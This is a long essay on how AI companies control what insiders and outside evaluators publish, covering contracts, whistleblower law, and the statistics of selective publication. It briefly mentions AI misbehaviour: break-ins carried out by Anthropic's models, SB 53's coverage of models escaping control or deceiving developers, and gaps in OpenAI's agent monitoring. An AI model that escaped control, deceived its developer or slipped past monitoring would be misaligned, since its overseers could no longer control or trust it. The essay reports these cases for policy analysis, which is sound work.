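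On 13 October, however, Reuters reported that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The story, carried by BNN Bloomberg as *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), attributes this to two unnamed people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to competitors. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once.

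The fear is reasonable, since an evaluator who goes from one company to its rival could hardly forget what the first one was doing. But another person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risks. This leads to arguments and redactions. An observer in the room could also discourage employees from talking frankly, even if the evaluators were free to publish what they heard.

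The companies' position seems to have shifted quickly. Both still wanted strict control on 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on, according to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. In reply to Reuters, the companies described these terms:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to publish | Evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves | Evaluators, since OpenAI doesn't want to approve whole reports |
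| What the company controls | It reviews and signs off reports by new firms while they learn how its models work | It usually removes secret details |
| What readers may learn about cuts | Not stated | Evaluators can say when the cuts were large |

Stan also mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, under which review firms may publish confidential details without the company's consent. If that summary is accurate, some AI companies have already accepted far looser terms than Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking.

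A right to sign off reports is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. The right may be temporary for each firm, but it applies to a new evaluator's first report, when readers have no track record to go on. In September Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Faculty, and acknowledged when it announced the arrangement that evaluation shouldn't work this way. Evaluators on these terms are second-party researchers, bound by the company's confidentiality rules even if nobody there tells them what to conclude.

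One clear advantage of OpenAI's terms for readers is that an evaluator may disclose large cuts. METR disclosed such cuts when Anthropic removed evidence from its assessment of how fast the company's research was speeding up. Readers who know that something is missing can at least discount the conclusions, which nobody could do with the Google papers whose authors had quietly deleted references to the company's products.

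Outside evaluators can still publish unwelcome results. In October, METR got deep access to OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents and published the gaps it found.

Evaluators have less power over whether they get access at all. On 9 September, the day Anthropic published its report on the four incidents, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the company had declined to submit its latest model to AISI. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that neither company would let AISI test its new models, the second such refusal by Anthropic within a month. Neither article shows that AISI lost access because it had published the Mythos 5 incident. But an evaluator that hopes to test the next model has a reason to be careful about what it publishes on the current one,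 even if its contract allows it to publish everything.

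## What contracts and the law allow a researcher to say without approval

A researcher whose employer refuses to publish a study can resign, but some of the contract's restrictions continue after the job ends. Google DeepMind's researchers in London already face long delays in publishing, and their contracts include a non-disparagement clause that forbids them from ever criticising the company.

### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

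Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who worked on electricity grid efficiency, drew public attention to the clause when she resigned in October 2026. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she left over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel.

Liguori had first tried to raise the subject inside the company. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that a senior manager turned down her request to discuss the Israeli contract at a team meeting. Liguori said that when she posted links to news articles about the contract, the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" for breaking a rule against aggressive language. She and more than 600 colleagues also unsuccessfully petitioned Google's chief executive not to work with the Pentagon.

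Liguori then criticised Google in public, although she believed her contract forbade it. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a BBC report, quotes her as saying that she didn't consider stating facts to be criticism. She also said that staff were afraid of retaliation. Google told the BBC that it had strict policies against retaliation and dedicated channels for employees to raise concerns safely.

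She was protesting military contracts, not the refusal of a paper. The clause matters for insider studies because colleagues who research Google's own models may have signed it too. After she left, employees in Google's AI division checked their contracts and found similar lifetime clauses, according to Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026).

On 3 November, The Washington Post reported that DeepMind researchers were petitioning their managers to remove the clause. Wilkins (2026), citing the newspaper in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, writes that dozens of employees had joined a discussion group about the clause and that some compared it to Orwell's *1984*. One employee said that if Google couldn't enforce the clause, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

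Google told the Post that it didn't plan to enforce the clause against people who had left. The company had begun removing the clause from new contracts but hadn't changed the old ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) describes the change more cautiously, as easier terms for new hires.

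Google's promise not to enforce the clause helps former employees most. Current staff on old contracts are best placed to write an insider study, but they still have the clause, and the promise does not cover them until they leave. Even for former employees, the promise is weaker than deleting the clause. A court might well hold Google to it if someone had relied on it, but that person would have to be willing to go to court against one of the world's richest companies.

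Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* on 1 December that Google was looking to amend existing contracts as well, but did not report that it had done so.

Deleting the clause would not end the duty of confidentiality, although The A.V. Club conflates the two by calling the clause an NDA. Without the clause, a researcher could publicly say that Google's safety testing was poor, but would still need permission to publish the internal test results that showed it.

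### What a union could change

DeepMind's London staff are also trying to win recognition for a union. In May 2026, 98% of voting Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind backed the attempt (Fortune, 2026). On 12 November, that union and another, Unite, applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that handles such disputes, for confirmation that they had enough support for a ballot (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). A union official said management had ignored the staff's concerns, while Google said it had acted in good faith from the outset.

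Staff had not yet voted when Steinhorn wrote. She says the union would represent 1,200 people, while Bot Mutiny gives roughly 1,000 in product-focused roles. The organisers mainly want a right to refuse work they consider unethical, such as technology that lets armies automate killing.

DeepMind argues that employees may bargain only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. British law partly supports this argument, since a union that wins recognition through the committee can insist on negotiating only pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree on more. The union could therefore win the vote and still have no power to make Google discuss the non-disparagement clause or its publication rules. It would probably have some influence anyway, because DeepMind can't easily replace its researchers.

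### OpenAI's exit agreements

Liguori told Steinhorn that she had found no other leading AI lab with such a restrictive clause. OpenAI had one until 2024, with a much more direct penalty. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, saw the agreement OpenAI gave departing employees. It forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all the equity they had already earned, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

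Within days of Piper's report in May 2024, OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would.

OpenAI's retreat was more complete than Google's has been so far, because OpenAI changed the legal position of people who had already signed. Its original terms were also harsher. A DeepMind employee accepts the clause on joining and risks a lawsuit by breaking it, whereas OpenAI asked departing employees to choose between their right to criticise and money they had already earned, when they could no longer negotiate over anything else.

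Altman's statement that OpenAI never took anyone's equity, even if true, is not much evidence about the agreement's effect, because people who kept quiet to protect their shares gave the company no reason to take them. The same is true of Google's promise not to sue.

### Three researchers leave OpenAI

OpenAI dropped its lifetime ban on criticism but kept its rules on confidential information. On 1 October 2026, it announced that it had parted ways with three researchers for breaking those rules. A spokesperson quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* said the researchers had handled such information "outside established company procedures" and broken the trust the work depends on.

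Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes the three as fired and interprets the decision as a sign of how much dissent OpenAI would tolerate. OpenAI's stated reason was the handling of information. Curi's article includes no reply from the three, so we can't compare their account with the company's or tell whether they had criticised OpenAI at all.

Neither OpenAI's quoted explanation nor Curi's article connects the departures with a research paper or identifies who received the information. The recipient matters a great deal in law. Sending a confidential file to a competitor, a journalist or the state attorney general goes outside company procedures, but the law may protect an employee who sends it to the attorney general.

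The case also shows that a company can tolerate employees' opinions while being strict about documents. Curi writes that AI companies let their top researchers criticise rivals and comment on the industry fairly freely on social media. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies backed a petition called "pacing the frontier", and when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and attacked the company's safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. Top researchers are unusually hard to replace, so their freedom may come more from bargaining power than from their contracts. A junior researcher with the same contract could reasonably be more careful.

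### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American state law with whistleblower rules specifically for developers of the most powerful AI models. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They may not use contracts or policies to stop certain employees from reporting certain dangers, and they may not retaliate against employees who make those reports.

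The protection depends on three conditions:

- **The employee's job.** The law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
- **The content.** The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's own rules on transparency.
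- **The recipient.** The employee may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered colleague who has authority to investigate or correct the problem.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model providing help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

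These conditions exclude most of the people who write insider studies. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities is probably covered, but an economist who studies job losses or someone who interviews colleagues about responsible AI probably isn't. California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees generally, but it mainly protects reports of suspected legal violations. Its list of recipients is similar, and neither list includes journalists or the public.

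SB 53 also requires the largest developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must give the employee monthly updates and pass the reports to its officers and directors at least quarterly. If a covered employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report probably contributed to it, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it had legitimate reasons to do the same thing anyway.

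### British and European law

DeepMind's London staff rely mainly on the Employment Rights Act 1996 for protection. Section 43J voids any term of an agreement between a worker and an employer "in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected disclosure. This includes settlement agreements, and the protection continues after a worker leaves. Google therefore can't use the lifetime clause against a protected disclosure, whatever it promises about enforcement.

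Section 43J voids only the part of the clause that conflicts with the Act, so the rest still applies. To be protected, a disclosure has to convey information, and the worker must reasonably believe that revealing it is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing. These include a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to someone's health or safety, and a deliberate attempt to conceal any of these. An employee who reveals that managers hid a dangerous test result could qualify, but the clause could still apply to one who writes that Google has lost its moral values, because that is an opinion.

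The Act makes it easiest to tell the employer. To tell a regulator on an official list, a worker must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the matter falls within that regulator's remit. Telling the public is harder still. The worker must not act for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. The worker must also normally have told the employer or a listed regulator already, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The law relaxes this last requirement if the wrongdoing is exceptionally serious.

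The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 also has stages, but it defines the last one more precisely. Since August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has applied the directive to reports of violations of that Act. The directive covers employees, former employees and contractors. They may report inside the company or directly to a public authority, including the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises makers of general-purpose models. No contract can waive these rights.

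Under Article 15 of the directive, people may go public if they first reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action within the time limit, normally three months. They may also go public at once if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little. Because Britain has left the EU, these rules would help a DeepMind researcher in Paris but generally not one in London.

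### Federal law in the United States

The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a House version. The bill would protect employees and contractors who tell federal officials, Congress or their own managers about a violation of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety. It would also stop companies from making staff sign these rights away. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

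The bill would cover many more people than SB 53 does, because its protections don't depend on an employee's job or require a risk of mass casualties. It still wouldn't protect someone who went to the press.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the commission to investigate whether the company's agreements had broken this rule. The rule could protect a researcher who believed that a company had misled investors about safety, but it would probably not cover a report about a flawed test that no investor had heard about.

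The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. This immunity does not cover a researcher who posts the secret on a website.

### Incidents that companies have to report

Companies have their own reporting duties, whether or not an employee speaks up. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

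SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly, as actual harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Anthropic reported no deaths or injuries from the break-ins it disclosed in July 2026, and said its models hadn't tried to hide what they did. SB 53 may therefore not have required the company to report them, and the public learned of them because it chose to publish.

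The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. This definition is broader than California's because it doesn't require 50 victims or $1 billion of damage.

The reports go to officials, and the public may never see them. California exempts them from its public records law and requires its Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027. These should give outsiders a rough idea of how many incidents companies report, but no way to compare a company's published account with the one it gave the state.

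### An example: a refused paper about a safety test

Suppose a researcher at a large AI company tests whether its newest model could help someone make a biological weapon. She discovers that a filter meant for customers was switched on during the tests, so the model refused questions it could have answered. Partly because of those tests, the company has already told the public that the model is safe. She writes a paper about the mistake, and the company refuses to let her publish it.

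None of these laws requires the company to change its mind. They limit how it may punish her for passing on certain information. The result depends on where she works and whom she tells:

| Whom she tells | California | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected if she reasonably believes there is a catastrophic danger or a violation | Protected if she reasonably believes it shows a danger or a breach of the law | Protected if she reasonably believes it shows a breach of the AI Act |
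| A public authority | The attorney general or a federal authority, on the same condition | A listed regulator, if she reasonably believes the matter is within its remit | A national authority or the AI Office, without telling the company first |
| Everyone, by posting the paper | Not protected by SB 53 | Protected only if posting it was reasonable and the other conditions hold | Protected after an authority fails to act, or in certain urgent or hopeless cases |

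In California, her job qualifies her for whistleblower protection under SB 53, but reporting the flaw alone may not be enough. A badly run test is not necessarily a catastrophic danger, since the model might pass a proper one. She probably has a better argument about what the company told the public, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which the company could rely on while nobody knew about the filter. That exception will be much harder to use if the company repeats the claim after she has told her manager, so it makes sense for her to report internally in writing and keep a record of the date.

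A researcher in London may count as having told her employer when she submits the paper for approval, if the paper sets out the facts. Finding a regulator to tell is harder because Britain has no general AI regulator. The Health and Safety Executive deals with dangers to the public from work activities, but it's far from clear that these include a chatbot's answers about weapons.

In Paris, she would have a more obvious authority to approach and a law that fits her complaint better. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. A test run with the wrong filter on could breach that duty even if the model turned out to be harmless.

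Posting the paper without approval is the riskiest choice everywhere. In California the company could dismiss the researcher and sue her for breach of confidence. The constitutional right to free speech would give her little protection, because it restrains the government, not private employers. The company probably also owns the copyright in a paper she wrote for her job. In London an employment tribunal would consider whom she told, how serious the danger was and what the company had done about her earlier warning. It would rule only after she had posted the paper, and quite possibly after she had lost her job.

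Even where the law lets the researcher go public, it protects only what she needs to reveal about the wrongdoing. A page explaining that the filter was on and that the company knew might be enough, and posting only that page would give her a stronger case than posting the full paper. The paper might also describe the test questions, the model's answers and the company's methods, some of which could help someone build a weapon.

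Her position would be much worse if her finding were only embarrassing. Twitter's researchers found that its timeline amplified some political parties more than others, and the Microsoft researchers heard that executives didn't care about responsible AI. Neither finding obviously showed a crime, a danger to anyone's safety or a breach of the AI Act. These laws also wouldn't have made Google approve the paper that preceded Timnit Gebru's departure. An employee can usually report such a finding to a manager, but that manager may be the person who refused to approve the paper.

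## How company approval changes what readers can conclude

In most of these seven cases, readers saw a finished paper, or no paper at all, and had to guess what the company had done to it. Only the researchers who studied Twitter's timeline said which of the company's teams had reviewed the manuscript.

| Case | What the insiders had access to | Who approved publication | What readers didn't get | What outsiders could check |
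|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2020: risks of language models | Published research, so they needed almost no inside access | Google approved submission, then ordered a withdrawal; the authors published anyway | Three authors' names, and a fourth's real name | Nearly all of the argument |
| Twitter, 2021: cropping and timeline | The cropping model, and records of which tweets people saw | Four company teams, for the timeline study | Individual viewing records | The cropping tests, which anyone could rerun, but only the last steps of the timeline analysis |
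| Microsoft, 2025: advocates for responsible AI | 16 colleagues, plus six people elsewhere | Not stated | The company's name, and which answers came from colleagues | The reasoning, but none of the interviews |
| Anthropic, 2025: its own engineers | Surveys, interviews and 200,000 transcripts | Anthropic, which published the study itself | Raw answers and transcripts | Whether the figures agree with outside trials |
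| OpenAI, 2025: economic research | Records of how people use ChatGPT | OpenAI | Allegedly, unfavourable findings about jobs | Only what OpenAI published |
| Google DeepMind, 2025: AI research | The lab's own models and methods | DeepMind, after several approvals | Reportedly, papers that could help rivals or embarrass Google | Nothing about the missing papers |
| Anthropic, 2026: break-ins by its models | 481 million transcripts and the models themselves | Anthropic, which published the reports itself | The victims' names and nearly all the transcripts | One full transcript, and a UK government investigation of a similar incident |

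Outsiders could generally check more of a study if the employees who wrote it had needed less from the company. The exception is Twitter's cropping audit, which outsiders could check because Twitter released the code.

### The arithmetic of selective publication

A simple calculation shows which conclusions become less reliable when a company can veto papers. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody outside these companies knows how many papers they refuse.

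Suppose an employee studies whether their company has a bad practice, such as skipping safety tests that it claims to run. The study finds the practice 80% of the time if it exists, and raises a false alarm 10% of the time if it doesn't. The company approves 45% of studies with an unfavourable finding. Now imagine 1,000 companies with the practice and 1,000 without it, with one such study at each.

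| | Companies with the practice | Companies without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study finds the practice | 800 | 100 | 8 |
| The company lets that finding out | 360 | 45 | 8 |
| No unfavourable finding appears, if companies have no veto | 200 | 900 | 0.22 |
| No unfavourable finding appears, if they have one | 640 | 955 | 0.67 |

Readers can update their odds that the practice exists by multiplying them by the number in the last column. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A reader who starts out thinking the practice is as likely as not to exist has odds of 1. A published unfavourable finding raises them to 8, or a probability of 89%.

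The veto doesn't change that figure, because it removes 55% of the true findings and 55% of the false alarms, so the ratio of true findings to false alarms stays at 8 to 1. At least on these assumptions, a reader would be wrong to distrust a damaging paper because the company approved it.

The veto makes readers' conclusions less reliable when no unfavourable paper appears. Without it, 200 of the companies with the practice would have no unfavourable paper because their studies missed the practice. With it, another 440 would have none because they blocked the paper. Among companies without the practice, the number with no unfavourable paper rises only from 900 to 955. A reader who started at even odds that a company has the practice, and then saw no unfavourable paper, should put the probability at 18% if companies have no veto and 40% if they do.

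Even the 40% figure assumes that every company did the study. If only half of them did, and their choice was unrelated to the practice, the ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.84, and readers can take little reassurance from silence. Outsiders are usually closer to this second situation, because they seldom know what a company has studied.

Suppose instead that readers know a study took place, and that the company publishes every favourable result. Silence then can only mean a refusal. The refused papers come from 440 companies with the practice and 55 without it, a ratio of 8 again, so readers learn as much from a refusal as they would have from publication. But if half of the favourable results also never appear, perhaps because nobody wrote them up, the ratio falls to about 1.07 and readers learn almost nothing from silence. The study that Scheuerman never got permission to publish may well be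 of this kind.

### When approval depends on the finding

Companies presumably don't refuse papers at random. Suppose that 600 of the 800 true findings are serious and 200 are mild, while 20 of the 100 false alarms are serious and 80 are mild. If the company approves 20% of the serious papers and 80% of the mild ones, it publishes 280 true findings and 68 false alarms. Learning that some unfavourable paper has appeared now multiplies the odds by only 4.1, and learning that none has appeared multiplies them by 0.77.

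Readers who look at what the paper found lose less information. A serious finding still multiplies the odds by 30 and a mild one by 2.5, as they would without a veto. But three-quarters of the true findings were serious, compared with only 43% of the published ones, so anyone who relies on the published studies will underestimate how bad things usually are.

Softening unfavourable papers can mislead readers more than stopping them, because it makes every reassuring paper weaker evidence. In the first set of numbers, if companies rewrite the other 55% of unfavourable papers to sound reassuring, reassuring papers come from 640 companies with the practice and 955 without it. Each one then multiplies the odds that its company has the practice by 0.67, instead of the 0.22 for an honest reassuring paper. Stopping the unfavourable papers doesn't weaken the reassuring ones, and someone might notice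 that papers are missing.

The edits that Google's lawyers reportedly made in 2020 were less drastic. They made serious findings sound milder, for example by changing "dangers" to "risks". If a company did this to three-quarters of the serious findings above and stopped nothing, a mild finding would multiply the odds by 6.8, up from 2.5. Readers who know that a company softens its papers should therefore take its mild self-criticism more seriously than the wording suggests, but readers usually don't know this.

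A company can also repeat a study until it gets a result it likes. If each study has a 20% chance of missing the practice, the chance that at least one of three independent studies misses it is 49%, so a single reassuring paper is much weaker evidence if the company left two others unpublished. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) suspect that Facebook has published selectively in a similar way. Its employees reported a substantial fall in hate speech after the company banned several key accounts at once. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper by Facebook about a measure that failed, and think it unlikely that this was the first measure it tried. They have no proof, since outsiders cannot see what Facebook chose not to publish.

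### What researchers have measured

The best measurements come from medicine, where companies pay for many of the trials of their own drugs. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by a network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored drug and device studies with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second.

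Sponsored medical studies were not found to be generally worse by the standard checks for bias, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often than in other studies, which looks a lot like softening the findings. This is a good reason to read a company's figures before its summary.

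Sponsored trials could also report better results because companies test better drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same competitors. For example, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that its maker, Wyeth, alone had funded, and in one of the three that others had funded. Across the whole sample, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker was involved. Oostrom counts a company as involved if it paid for the trial or if an author was affiliated with it, so the figure includes studies by company insiders.

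Most of that gap came from selective publication, since much of it disappeared when Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data. The trials' measured characteristics, such as dose, length and the patients' age, explained little of it. So the companies seem to have run fairly ordinary trials and then published the ones with favorable results.

Even among sponsored trials, those with company employees as authors more often favour the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that the results favoured the sponsor in 91.5% of trials with an industry author and 78.8% of those without. Companies may assign their own staff to their most promising drugs, so this comparison is weaker evidence than Oostrom's.

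For technology companies, researchers have mostly measured how common industry ties are, and much less often how they affect findings. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. Only 8% had an author employed by industry, but 49% had at least one author who had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, and readers could have learned of a tie from the paper itself in only 20%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.

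Company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. This fits the suspicion that companies prefer studies that put the responsibility on users, but it could also mean that they support researchers who already held that view. The study's results are consistent with both explanations. The study also did not test whether papers with company ties reach more favorable conclusions about the companies.

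There is even less evidence on AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) found that industry-funded papers get more citations and increasingly cite one another. That could spread a company's view of a subject, but citation counts don't show whether the view is wrong.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues' 2025 article gives a more direct example of how a company's choices can tilt a result. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. In an early study of Facebook's benefits for wellbeing, Meta's researchers used a looser threshold of 10%. In a later collaboration with academics on the 2020 election, leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump. The probability of getting a result at least that large by chance was 1.5%, but it rose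 to 7.6% after the researchers corrected for having tested many outcomes, so they called the result not significant. It would have been significant under the earlier study's threshold. The comparison shows how much room researchers have in deciding which results count as significant. It isn't evidence of a plan, because the correction was respectable and different people ran the two studies ten years or more apart.

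### How far drug trials resemble interview studies

The 1.27 figure from drug trials doesn't apply to a paper about Microsoft's staff. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that researchers can compare drug trials by sponsor because most reports declare their funding and trials within a field are fairly uniform. Interview studies have no common outcome to compare, and two teams can both be right even if they ask different people different questions.

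It's also harder to tell which result the sponsor wants than it is in a drug trial. Wyeth wanted Effexor to do well, but the Microsoft researchers had reasons to favor either result. Some insider studies are much closer to drug trials because the company's preference is easier to identify. Twitter's cropping audit produced a number that could embarrass the company, while Anthropic's survey reported a figure that could help sell its product.

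The bias arises in the same way at AI companies as at drug companies, because both see a study's result before deciding whether to publish it. Drug regulators receive unpublished trials, and Oostrom could use data on such trials to estimate what was missing. There is no comparable collection of unpublished studies from AI companies, so outsiders can't tell whether the effect there is smaller than in medicine or several times larger.

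### Outsiders have biases and poorer access

A defender of insider research could fairly reply that research by outsiders is no better. Some of the tech workers whom Scheuerman met thought academics wanted a "clickbait headline", and the head of data science at a small company felt that academics treated people in business as greedy and soulless. An outsider who expects a scandal can find one in ambiguous evidence, and a study that reports a scandal is easier to publish than one that finds none.

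Critics of industry also make mistakes. In their 2025 article, Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract "published work", but the paper hadn't been published, and Google disputes that it fired her. In the 2026 study, some of the same researchers disclose their own links to industry, including West's part in a $50,000 Meta grant and Microsoft's support for a centre that two of them belong to. They deserve credit for disclosing these links, but the links also show how hard it is to find anyone without ties to industry.

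Outside evaluators may also think too much like the people they evaluate. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning that evaluators and AI company staff belong to the same circles and share ideas about which risks matter. Chowdhury, who once led Twitter's ethics team, now belongs to a foundation for independent evaluation, so she has a stake in this argument too.

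Limited access is a bigger problem than company approval. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers. Continuing the earlier illustration, suppose an outsider's study detects the bad practice 30% of the time when it exists, and still raises a false alarm 10% of the time when it doesn't. A published finding then multiplies the odds that the practice exists by 3, and a study that finds nothing multiplies them by 0.78. The insider's figures, including the effect of the veto, were 8 and 0.67. On these numbers, readers learn more from an insider subject to a veto than from an independent outsider, whether or not a finding is published. When no finding is published, the insider's advantage disappears if the company approves fewer than about 31% of unfavourable papers, or if readers don't know that the insider did a study.

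Insiders' access is a good reason to have insider studies, but it doesn't justify letting companies veto them. One expert interviewed in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) objects to the assumption that AI companies must know what they're talking about because they employ the best scientists. Even a company that does employ the best scientists can stop them from publishing.

### Remedies and their costs

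The easiest remedy is for authors to state in the paper who at the company reviewed it, what each reviewer could demand and what changed as a result. Twitter's timeline researchers did most of this in 2021, and it doesn't seem to have hurt anyone. Such a statement mainly helps against softening, which readers otherwise can't detect. Companies might object that it would reveal legal advice, but authors could say that lawyers had removed a finding and leave out what the lawyers wrote.

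However, the statement would go through the same review as the rest of the paper, so a company that deletes findings could delete it too. Voluntary disclosure also has a poor record, as the 42% of supposedly unconflicted social media papers shows. Journals could require the statement and penalise false ones, but they have no such power over reports on a company's own website, where Anthropic published both its survey and its incident reports.

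METR, an outside reviewer, tries in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* to mark every place where its conclusions rely on evidence that Anthropic hasn't made public.

Registering a study in advance deals with the missing papers. The researchers file a dated public plan before they collect data, so outsiders know the study exists and can ask what became of it. When outsiders know about a study, silence about its results could multiply the odds by as much as 8. In 2005 the leading medical journals began to refuse unregistered trials, and Oostrom found a significantly smaller sponsorship effect afterwards. Other rules and habits changed around the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decrease.

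A journal requirement to register studies in advance would work less well at AI companies than at drug makers. Drug makers need the journals because doctors read them, while AI companies mostly don't need them. Some studies also can't be registered in advance, since nobody can register an investigation of a break-in before the break-in happens. A company that already holds the data can look at the answer before registering the study. Plans can also change even when researchers are honest. In the Meta election collaboration, one paper disclosed about three dozen departures from its plan, and it came out only later that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period.

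A registry would also tell competitors what a company is working on, and it might discourage awkward studies altogether. The second concern is reasonable, since four Meta employees have alleged that the company's lawyers advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about children who use its virtual reality products. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that companies could at least disclose which experiments they ran, even if they keep the results private. This would reveal less to competitors and still show readers how much research goes unpublished.

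Agreed publication rights go further because they limit the company's veto. Scheuerman recommends that researchers who sign an NDA negotiate exceptions that let them publish useful findings. This is probably easiest before either side knows whether the results will be embarrassing. An employee has less bargaining power than a visiting academic, but a company could give all its research staff the same terms. For instance, it could give reviewers a fixed number of weeks to remove trade secrets and forbid them to remove findings.

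Someone would then have to decide what counts as a secret. Kalkar and colleagues want a neutral arbitrator to settle disputes over evaluators' access to information, and a separate panel of experts to review contested findings. Under their proposal, evaluators would record a plan before testing and explain any later changes. The company and an oversight body would see the full report, and the public would get a shorter statement of what the evaluators tested, what they concluded and what they couldn't assess. The design is sensible for outside evaluators, and parts of it would suit employees, but it's slow and expensive, and most of the bodies it relies on don't exist yet. California passed a law in September 2026 to certify independent evaluators, but it doesn't require any company to use one.

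For now, the terms of outside evaluators' access depend on what each company offers. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. It added that some relevant information had to stay private because it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors a month later. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September.

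Who pays also matters. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better than paying the evaluator itself. Neither would help employees, whose salaries would still come from the company they study.

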